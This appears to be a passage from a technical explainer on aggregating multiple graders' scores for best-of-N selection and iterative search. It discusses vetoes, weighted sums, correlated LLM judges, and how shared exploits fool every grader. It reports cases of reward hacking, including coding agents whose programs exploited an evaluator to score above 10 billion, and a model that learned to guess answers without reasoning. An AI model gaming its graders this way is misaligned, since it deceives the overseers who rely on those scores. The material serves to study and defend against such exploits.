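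On many panels, each grader checks a separate requirement. One might check whether a program is correct, another whether it is safe, and a third what it costs to run. These graders can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a program that is correct and cheap to run but has serious security holes should get two high scores and a low one. OpenAI's training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives each response one score for safety and another for helpfulness.

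An approval also means less when a grader checks only one thing. In an example from Lifshitz and colleagues, five graders check a wrong answer to a math problem. The grader responsible for unit conversions approves the answer because the problem has no units to convert. It did its own check correctly, but a vote count treats its approval as support for the answer. Three of the other graders caught the error, so the majority was still right. If only one grader had been checking for that error, the others would have outvoted it.

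This distinction holds only if graders judge their requirements separately. When a judge scores a whole list of criteria at once, a good impression on one may raise its scores on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason.

### Three graders, three requirements

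Suppose a developer wants a program that is correct and cheap to run, but it must be safe. Three graders score correctness, safety and cost from 0 to 10, where a high cost score means a cheap program. A safety score below 6 is unacceptable. Program D scores 10 for correctness, 2 for safety and 9 for cost. In the same order, program E scores 8, 7 and 5, and program F scores 6, 6 and 6.

| Rule | D | E | F | Choice |
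|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.00 | D |
| Median | 9 | 7 | 6 | D |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 6 | F |
| Safety at least 6, then mean of the other two | rejected | 6.5 | 6.0 | E |
| Mean minus the largest weighted shortfall | 4.33 | 5.00 | 4.67 | E |
| Log-sigmoid sum, reference 6 | −4.08 | −1.75 | −2.08 | E |

(The last two rules are explained below.)

The mean and the median choose the unsafe program, and a majority vote with a bar of 6 would accept it by two votes to one. Ignoring the lone 2 would have been reasonable if all three graders had been scoring overall quality, but here it comes from the only grader that checks for safety.

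The minimum avoids D but also rejects E, because E's lowest score is a 5 for cost. It penalizes a weak cost score as much as a weak safety score. F is less correct and less safe than E, and its only advantage is a slightly lower cost.

If a panel has several graders for each requirement, the developer can combine scores in two stages. Within a requirement, the graders measure the same thing, so the mean or the median is suitable. If three safety graders score D at 2, 3 and 8, the median is 3 and D still fails. A different rule can then combine the scores across requirements. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest a similar method for future work, grouping graders by what they check and then voting across the groups. That would stop ten correctness graders from outvoting one safety grader, but the correctness and cost groups could still outvote the safety group.

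### Weighted sums

The simplest way to make safety count for more is to give it a larger weight. If correctness and cost share the remaining weight equally, E beats D once safety has more than 37.5% of the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving safety twice the weight of other goals in a chat model, but warns that helpfulness can still outweigh safety when the scores are added.

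Giving safety enough weight to prevent this also rewards programs for being safer than the developer needs. To guarantee that a program with a safety score of 2 never beats one with a 6, safety needs more than 5/7 of the weight. But then a program that scores 10 for safety and 1 for everything else beats one that scores 6 for safety and 10 for everything else.

*Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) points out that, under standard mathematical conditions, some weight on safety in a weighted sum gives the same choice as a safety threshold. Those conditions can easily fail in a small pool. Suppose three candidates have task scores of 10, 5 and 4 and safety scores of 2, 6 and 10. With a safety threshold of 6, the second candidate wins. Under a weighted sum, it beats the first only if a safety point is worth more than 1.25 task points, and it beats the third only if a safety point is worth less than 0.25,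 so no weight selects it. Even when a suitable weight exists, it may differ for the next pool.

Adjusting each requirement's weight precisely may not be worth much effort when no requirement is essential. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed and changed only the weighting and grouping. Neither change gave a consistent improvement, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. But it compared ways of weighting criteria, so it provides little evidence about whether to use a veto.

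### A veto on one requirement, then a ranking

The most direct way to express "it must be safe" is to reject every candidate below a safety threshold and rank the rest on the other requirements. In the example, this rule chooses E. It rejects D regardless of D's correctness and cost scores, and it gives no credit for safety above the threshold.

Giving one grader a veto rejects far fewer good candidates than giving every grader a veto. In the earlier panel of five graders who each approve 90% of good candidates, giving all five a veto rejects 41% of the good ones, while giving only the safety grader a veto rejects 10%. If the developer has several safety graders, it can choose how many of them must reject a candidate to block it in the same way as for any panel of similar graders.

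A filter can reject every candidate in the pool. If 30% of candidates are safe, a pool of 5 contains no safe candidate 17% of the time, while a pool of 20 almost always contains one. The developer needs a fallback, such as drawing more candidates or returning nothing.

The threshold should come from labelled examples. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes one way to find it. A small language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored their harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The researchers divided the scale into six equal bands and had GPT-4 judge what share of the responses in each band were harmless. The share was over 90% in the bands above −12, so they suggest −12 as a threshold.

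That leaves up to 10% of the passing responses harmful, and the share among *selected* responses could be higher. If harmful responses tend to look more helpful, ranking by helpfulness will pick them disproportionately often. A developer should therefore check the responses that win the ranking as well as those that pass the filter. (The paper's own method is also looser than a strict filter. It builds a response piece by piece and requires the safety score to reach the threshold only on average.)

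Ranking can also undo some of a filter's benefit. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves that filtering a language model's output by expected safety, as the model writes, never makes the output less safe on average. The theorem doesn't cover a later ranking on a different requirement. If a pool has safety scores of 6, 9, 9 and 10 and the threshold is 6, the filter removes nothing, and the ranking may choose the candidate that scored 6, although a random choice would average 8.5. The filter still guarantees that the winner's safety score is at least 6.

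A formula can do the same job as a filter when the scores are 0 or 1. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score for the main requirement by a factor that rises when other requirements are met, so a candidate that fails the main requirement gets zero. Suppose the main requirement is correctness, the other is brevity, and no answer in the pool meets both. A long correct answer and a short wrong one tie under a sum, which gives each 1 point, and under the minimum, which gives each 0, but the formula ranks the correct answer higher.

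Li and colleagues tested the formula in training rather than selection, which is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit the rule. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and included a reward for short answers. The model trained with the formula solved 58.1% of math problems within four attempts. Training on the sum or the minimum achieved only about 22%, because the model learned to guess without showing any reasoning. Training on correctness alone achieved 63.4%, so the formula still lost some accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

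### Between the sum and the minimum

Some rules penalize a weak requirement heavily without ignoring the others. One comes from *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which selects corrected versions of an AI agent's failed attempts in three steps:

1. Reject any candidate that misses a threshold on three of the four scores. This removes corrections that are invalid or merely refuse the task.
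2. Reject any candidate that another one beats on at least one score and matches or beats on all the rest.
3. Favor the remaining candidates with the highest weighted sum minus λ times the largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score.

The last step is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. With λ = 0, it is a weighted sum, and with equal weights and a very large λ, it ranks candidates by their lowest score. In the example with equal weights, D wins when λ is below 1/3, E wins between 1/3 and 2, and F wins above 2. The table uses λ = 1.

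An earlier compromise comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted a score for the probability that a response is good on *every* requirement. They count a response as good on a requirement if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the response's score for requirement i and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. If judgments on the different requirements are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

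$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two requirements. One response has a 90% chance of being good on each. Another has a 45% chance on the first requirement and a 99% chance on the second. Adding the raw scores gives a tie, because the second response's excellent score makes up for its poor one. But the chance of being good on both is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second, a factor of 1.8, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks the first response higher.

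The rule works this way because log σ rises almost linearly well below the reference and flattens out above it, so raising a score that is already good adds almost nothing to the total. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on a requirement, an exploit on that grader can add at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.11, however large the inflated score. The cap gives little protection when an exploit makes the only safety grader score an unsafe response as safe, because raising the probability from 1% to 99% adds 4.6.

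The rule also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. With ten requirements, a response with a 90% chance of meeting each has a 35% chance of meeting them all. A response with a 99% chance on nine and a 40% chance on safety has a 37% chance, so it ranks higher. This happens because the goal treats a failure on any requirement as equally bad. The independence assumption also makes the rule unsuitable when several graders check the same requirement. If three graders each reported a 90% chance that a response is safe, the rule would give a combined chance of 73%.

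In the best-of-N test, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harmlessness, with pools of up to 191 responses. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the median ordinary response on both. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best weighted sum, and its choices had more balanced scores. However, the test favored it because the rule's reference scores were also estimates of the median, so it aimed at almost exactly what the test measured. Wang and colleagues compared it only with weighted sums, so their results don't show whether it is better than the minimum or a simple filter. Li and colleagues cite the rule as an existing method in their 2026 comparison but leave it out of the main experiments.

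### Unsafe actions that look safe

All these rules depend on the safety score being right. The robot study mentioned earlier, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, shows what happens when that score is wrong. At each step, a model controlling a robot arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted their results. Based on the prediction, each candidate got a safety score from −1 to 0 and a task score from −1 to 1, and the robot carried out the one with the highest average of the two. The 60 tasks had rules about how to grasp objects and about avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands.

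The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by random amounts, typically about 10 centimeters in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The same simulator without errors supplied the true scores. Averaged over the three errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the accurate simulator and 75 candidates, 49.8% of attempts were completed safely and 4.5% had a safety violation.

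The study distinguishes two kinds of unsafe choice. In an *accepted* unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but the action's task score outweighs the safety penalty. By the paper's formula, a single violation in the five predicted steps lowers the safety score by 0.2, so the unsafe action still ranks above a safe one if its task score is more than 0.2 higher. Accepted unsafe choices can happen even with a perfect simulator. In a *missed* unsafe choice, the simulator predicts no violation, but the action causes one.

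Filtering out every action predicted to be unsafe eliminates the accepted unsafe choices but not the missed ones, which were wrongly predicted to be safe. The researchers applied this filter to saved decisions from 40 of the 60 tasks, using the version with errors in object positions. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a dangerous action that is predicted to be safe and scores well on the task.

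The exact size of that increase is uncertain. With 5 candidates, the filter rejected every action at 268 decisions, and the count leaves those out. With 75 candidates, it always found an action predicted to be safe, so the count includes every decision. Some of the 66 extra unsafe choices may come from these harder decisions. But the other two errors show the same trend without this problem. Missed unsafe choices under the original weighted rule rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter would have made the same choices in those cases, because if an action predicted to be safe has the highest combined score, it also has the highest task score among the actions predicted to be safe.

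The study applied the filter only to saved decisions, so it doesn't show how a robot using the filter throughout a task would perform.

The researchers also tried changing the weights on safety and task progress. They fitted one pair of weights for each type of error, to maximize the true reward of the selected actions, and tested the weights with 75 candidates:

| Simulator error | Safe completion, original → fitted weights | Violations, original → fitted weights |
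|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Only the last row improves on both measures, and only slightly. The best result came from one group of tasks near human hands, where fitted weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 and cut violations from 6 to 2. The researchers chose that group after seeing the results. The test also changed how much randomness the selection used, so the weights may not explain all the differences.

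When the errors were in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was exactly zero, presumably because the predicted safety scores were so noisy that ignoring them gave a higher average reward. That weight may maximize average reward, but few developers would want it in a robot working near people.

Both scores came from the same simulator, so they weren't independent. If the simulator puts a cup in the wrong place, it can wrongly predict both that the arm will reach the cup and that the arm will avoid a hand beside it. A separate safety grader, such as one using its own camera, might catch some of the missed unsafe choices, but the study didn't test one.

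### Weights fitted to known answers

Fitted weights have worked better when the graders all measure the same quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several models in a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. Each language model's score for a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives that response, and a reward model contributes its ordinary score. SLOP multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It then either takes the response with the highest total or chooses one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen.

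A program fits the weights on 200 questions with known answers, adjusting them step by step to increase the expected share of correct selections. The weights don't have to add up to one, and they can be negative. A negative weight makes SLOP more likely to select responses that the grader scores low.

One experiment tested how well this protects against a bad grader. A model that answers science questions about images was right 63.4% of the time on its own. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. Following the reward model completely matched its accuracy, so a poor one made the answers much less accurate. With fitted weights, the reward model had less influence as its accuracy fell. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, its weight became negative and the combination improved again, because its approval now indicated a wrong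 answer.

This is a useful defense against a grader that is often wrong, but it wasn't tested against a rare exploit. The artificial grader made errors at a fixed rate, and each question had at most five possible answers. A grader that is right on almost every ordinary response and badly wrong on one in a thousand would look excellent on 200 calibration questions and get a large weight.

A second experiment used school math problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them. The table gives the percentage of selections that were correct, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200.

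| Model writing the answers | No selection | Equal weights | Best simple best-of-N rule | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points in the first three rows. They beat the best simple rule (either one model's scores or the plain sum) by only 1 to 3 points. For answers from the two weakest writers, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four. This suggests that much of the gain comes from identifying the best grader.

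The best weights also depend on how the graders' errors vary together, since two graders that make the same mistakes shouldn't both count fully. In a simplified model, the ideal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where μ contains each grader's average score advantage for correct answers and Σ describes how those advantages vary together. Computing weights from this formula with the calibration data was unreliable. The results were within a point of those from fitted weights for two of the four writers, but only 43.4% for Gemma-3-1B, no better than without selection.

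Every SLOP experiment had accuracy as its only goal. Fitting weights for separate requirements would be harder, because the calibration data must also show how bad a violation is. If the best-looking candidate is unsafe on 1% of prompts, 200 prompts will contain about two such cases, and the weight on safety will depend largely on those two. A developer can avoid this by giving the safety grader a veto with its own threshold and fitting weights only for the graders that rank the remaining candidates.

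## Which exploits pass under every rule?

Every rule compared so far protects against an exploit only if the exploit fails on at least one grader. Suppose a bad candidate gets 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 from five graders, and an exploit raises each score by 4. The mean, the median and the minimum all rise by 4. The variance-penalized score and the lower confidence bound also rise by 4, because the graders disagree as much as before. If the bar for approval is 6, all five graders approve the candidate, so it passes both a majority vote and a single-grader veto.

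An exploit can raise a candidate's score more under a strict rule than under the mean. If it moves all five graders' scores to the top of a 0 to 10 scale, the mean rises by 6, the lower bound (z = 1.96) by 6.6 and the minimum by 7, because disagreement among the graders no longer keeps the lower bound and the minimum below the mean.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find such an exploit. Scores of 8, 9, 8, 7 and 8 could come from a candidate of quality 4 that every grader overrates by about 4 points, or from a candidate of quality 8 that they score about right. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a person's verdict or the result of running a program. Eisenstein and colleagues report real examples, including lists and copied passages that all their graders rewarded.

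### The effective number of graders

In most real panels, the graders' errors fall somewhere between fully shared and independent, and the effective number of graders measures where. Let each grader's error have variance σ², and let φ be the average correlation between two graders' errors.

1. The variance of the sum of the k errors is k variances plus k(k−1) covariances, which average φσ². That makes kσ² + k(k−1)φσ².
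2. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error, σ²(1 + (k−1)φ)/k.
3. The mean of m independent graders would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

m equals k when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/φ, so graders with an average correlation of 0.25 are never worth more than four independent ones. The formula also works for yes-or-no verdicts if an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0.

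### What correlation does to a veto

The formula describes the mean, but correlation affects vetoes too. The five graders from the earlier example each approve 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. Suppose all five adopt a single grader's verdict on a share φ of the candidates and decide independently on the rest. The correlation between any two graders is then φ among good candidates and also φ among bad ones.

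| φ | Effective graders | Veto: good missed | Veto: bad accepted | Majority: good missed | Majority: bad accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 41.0% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 34.8% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 28.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 22.4% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

When graders' errors are correlated, a single-grader veto rejects fewer good candidates, because graders who wrongly reject good candidates tend to reject the same ones. But a correlation of only 0.2 also multiplies the share of bad candidates that pass the veto by more than 100, so a developer who chose the veto for its calculated 0.03% would be relying on a figure that is far too low. The share that passes a majority vote rises by about half.

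The choice between the two rules also matters less as correlation grows. At φ = 1, both are the same as asking one grader.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

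The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. The nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, rather than about 0.02%.

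Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task of choosing between two hypotheses (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
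| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and tied with it on MNLI, where the gap was within the noise. Its lead is probably a little too large because it was chosen from nine judges using the same items that measure its accuracy, which is another case of the winner's curse. But the standard error of an 84% accuracy on 1,000 items is only 1.2 points, too small to explain the 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

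Better aggregation hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

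Adding judges or drawing them from more companies didn't help much either. Panels of five already had an effective number of 1.96 on average, and removing one judge from the full panel improved its accuracy in six of nine cases. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Many of the MNLI pairs were ambiguous to people too, but that doesn't explain the result. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and the effective number was still only 2.67 on those.

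Panels helped in some other studies but not in others. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge majority vote was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. On one task in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, below the best single judge's 0.63. Weights fitted by regression raised the score to 0.65, and choosing a different jury for each item did better still. Liu's jury, whose members solved each problem themselves instead of scoring answers, is also evidence that panels can help.

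### Better judges can share more errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found more correlation among stronger judges than among weaker ones. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, their average correlation was 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 on a 400-pair subset, making them equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. These three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

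A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges, counting ties as wrong. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had an effective number of 3.83 but was slightly less accurate than the three leading models, at 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. The effective number only measures how much the graders repeat one another, so a developer also needs to know how often each one is right.

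The effective number implied by the votes can rise while decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in only the few judges most swayed by the order of the two responses, by changing the reference answers on up to 20% of the pairs and leaving all the votes unchanged. The majority was wrong on at least 98.8% of the changed pairs, yet the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, because the judges now differed in their errors instead of sharing them.

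Something similar occurs in unaltered data. Removing one cluster of correlated judges corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority decisions on RewardBench, though this count leaves out any right decisions that the removal would have made wrong. Hossain and colleagues built two filters to discount correlated votes, but neither beat a plain majority vote on any of eight sets of factual claims.

### Where an extra check helps

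If more judges of the same kind add little, a different kind of evidence might add more. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge 3,241 programs written by seven other models. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests.

The panel's effective number fell slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the judges had split 4 to 3, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. Accuracy on the other programs couldn't change, because replacing one vote can't overturn a majority of 5 to 2 or wider.

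Shu also tried running the tests only after a 4–3 split and using the result to decide. This raised accuracy to 85.6% with about a sixth of the test runs. However, the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best judge 87.2%, so a developer who could drop the panel would have done better using either one alone.

An exploit that fools every grader produces a unanimous vote, so a check that runs only after a split vote would miss it. Even among ordinary programs, 370 of the panel's 569 errors came on votes of 5 to 2 or wider, and on those votes the panel accepted 39% of the faulty programs. To catch a shared exploit, a developer has to run the outside check on the candidate that is about to win, however large its majority. With best-of-N selection, this requires one check per selection.

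### From ordinary candidates to winners

These studies measured errors on ordinary items, not on candidates that had already won a selection. Shared errors matter more among winners. Suppose nine graders' errors are normally distributed and have Kohli's correlation of 0.391 because of one error common to all nine. Averaging can't reduce the common error, so it makes up 85% of the winner's expected overestimate, compared with 39% if a single grader had chosen. Disagreement among the nine graders gives no information about the common error.

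An average correlation also gives little information about rare exploits. A feature that appears in one candidate out of 10,000 has only a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of 1,000, and it would barely change φ if it did.

φ also does not determine how often all the graders fail at once. If three graders each err on 10% of candidates, and any two err together on 1%, their errors are uncorrelated and the effective number is 3. Yet all three could err together on anywhere from 0 to 1% of candidates, whereas full independence would make it 0.1%. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 paper by Josef Chen that establishes the same limit for votes among language models.

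### Exploits in larger pools

Once a panel has a few graders, a candidate that fools all of them is more likely to have one exploit that works on every grader than a separate exploit for each. Suppose each of three graders is fooled by 1% of candidates, independently of the other two. A candidate then has a 0.01³, or one in a million, chance of fooling all three, so a pool of 10,000 contains 0.01 such candidates on average. If one candidate in 10,000 has an exploit that works on all three graders, the same pool contains one on average.

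| Candidates | Expected to fool all three by coincidence | Expected with the shared exploit | Chance of at least one shared exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A fourth grader like the others would make the coincidences 100 times rarer but wouldn't reduce the shared exploits. With only two graders, coincidences and shared exploits would be equally common. So a third grader is worth having, but beyond that the developer is better protected by drawing fewer candidates. Cutting the pool from 10,000 to 100 lowers the chance that it contains a shared exploit from 63% to 1%. The best candidate in a smaller pool is weaker on average. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 for the best of 10,000.

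The robot study found the same danger with a single simulator, where larger pools led to more unsafe actions that looked safe.

### The pool size beyond which quality falls

Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which more selection starts to lower true quality the hacking threshold. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates whose score is at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. Best-of-N selection then achieves an average quality of

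$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

and the threshold is the N at which this peaks. Besides the single peak described earlier, their conditions allow quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

In a simple case of the shared exploit, one in 10,000 candidates has the exploit and gets the top scores despite having a quality of 0. The graders score all other candidates perfectly, and both scores and quality are percentiles.

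| Candidates | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |

The threshold is about 100, or one divided by the square root of the exploit's frequency. An exploit 100 times rarer would raise the threshold only tenfold. The exact figure depends on how much the best honest candidate improves as the pool grows. If quality is normally distributed and exploited candidates are average, the threshold is about 900, because that improvement continues for longer.

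A developer can also keep a large pool but favor high scores less strongly. In the version that Khalaf and colleagues study, candidate i is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\theta x_i}$, where $x_i$ is its score. The choice is random at θ = 0 and approaches best-of-N selection as θ grows. In the example above, with percentiles as scores, a pool of 10,000 and θ = 100, an exploited candidate is chosen about 1% of the time and average quality is 0.98. But best-of-100 selection achieves the same quality with a hundredth of the candidates. Softer selection therefore compensates for too large a pool but does no better than a pool of the right size.

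Their experiments support this. In one, a language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the researchers made the grader wrong only about the responses it scored highest. When the errors affected the top 5%, the best θ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N selection in pools of about 50 or more. In another, they used graders like those of Coste and colleagues and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as the pool grew, softer selection with the best θ reached the peak quality and kept it there. For a grader whose scores were always at odds with true quality, the best θ was zero.

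Finding the best θ or N requires true scores for some candidates. At large N, only the top-ranked candidates affect the outcome, so a developer can collect most of the true scores there.

Khalaf and colleagues tested one grader at a time. Combining several graders' scores cautiously may raise the threshold number of answers, since Coste and colleagues saw no decline up to 12,500 answers with the minimum or the variance penalty. But it can't do this for an exploit that raises every grader's score equally.

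### Building new candidates from past winners

The calculations so far assume that all candidates come from the same source and that selection happens once. Many systems instead select in rounds. A program proposes changes to the current best prompts, code or AI pipelines, scores the results and builds the next round from the winners.

In 500 rounds with 20 new candidates each, if every new candidate has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a shared exploit, the chance that the exploit appears at some point is 63%, the same as in a single pool of 10,000. But if it appears in round 100 and wins, candidates in the remaining 400 rounds inherit it and may strengthen it, because any version that raises the scores further wins again.

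Afrin and Shihab extend their limit on the winner's overestimate to searches of this kind, provided that at every step, given everything that happened before, the graders' errors still average zero and do not have unusually heavy tails. A search that has found an exploit breaks this condition because the graders will predictably overrate its next candidates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related problem in training. A system can move away from the examples on which its grader was reliable, and updating the grader alongside the system can leave both settled on a shared exploit.

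*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on repeated rounds. The system searches for programs that pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of the radii. In each round, a coding agent modifies an earlier program, usually a high-scoring one, and an automatic evaluator scores the result. A second agent then reads the code and can veto the new program as a parent for later ones if the code exploits the evaluator.

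The second agent flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-codex's programs in one version of the system and 16.6% in another. It flagged none from a smaller model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini. Without the veto, GPT-5.2-codex's highest score was above 10 billion, although the best known packings score about 2.64.

Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't show that the veto improved the search with the stronger model, although they write that it did. After they discarded every score above 3, the best remaining score without the veto was 2.63599 in both versions of the system. With the veto, it was 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. The search without the veto found good packings despite the exploits among its possible parents, perhaps because it kept five separate populations and took 30% of its parents from lower-scoring programs.

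Discarding scores above 3 is itself a second grader that takes little compute, and it was enough to remove these crude exploits from the final results. It would miss an exploit that scored 2.7. The experiment covers one task with two runs per setting, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the second agent flagged a legitimate program.

Other work describes panels in such searches without testing them against exploits. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has several evaluators vote in every round on which reward function to keep. The stated aim is to reduce variance. Averaging does this well, but an exploit that fools every evaluator would still get all the votes. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to improve computer systems, recommends scoring correctness, efficiency and robustness together, adding adversarial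 tests, and limiting which parts of a program the search may edit. This last step seems especially useful because it removes some exploits instead of relying on graders to notice them.

No published study appears to have run the same multi-round search under the mean, the minimum and a veto, then compared the winners using an independent measure of quality. Comparisons from one-off selection may not carry over to multi-round search.

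### Keeping one grader out of the search

A held-out grader scores only the final winner, after it has been chosen. Because this grader can't help a candidate win by overrating it, a large gap between the grader's score and the panel's suggests an exploit.

Some recent systems work this way. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Its held-out evaluation starts only after the chosen harness is final, and the search never receives the results. In *ROOT* (2026), which searches for reward functions for simulated robots, one model gives feedback during the search and a separate panel scores the selected behavior afterward. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting exploits in programming, combines held-out tests with language-model judges, a check for edited test files, and human review.

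The held-out grader should have different weaknesses from the panel's graders. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, graders from the same pretraining run as the selecting grader would have missed more than half of its overestimate. Kohli's results suggest that a model from another company may not be different enough either. Where possible, it is safer to run a program, measure a physical result or ask a person.

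A developer with four graders has to decide whether to use the fourth in the search or hold it out. Giving it a veto blocks exploits that only it can detect, but over many rounds the search will also find candidates that the fourth wrongly passes. Holding it out gives a less biased final measurement, but the developer may spend the whole search on an exploit that the fourth would have caught in the first round.

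A held-out grader also loses its independence if the developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose it catches 90% of the exploits that fool the panel. In a single final check, such an exploit has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer restarts the search after every rejection, and each search ends in a different exploit, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is 65%.
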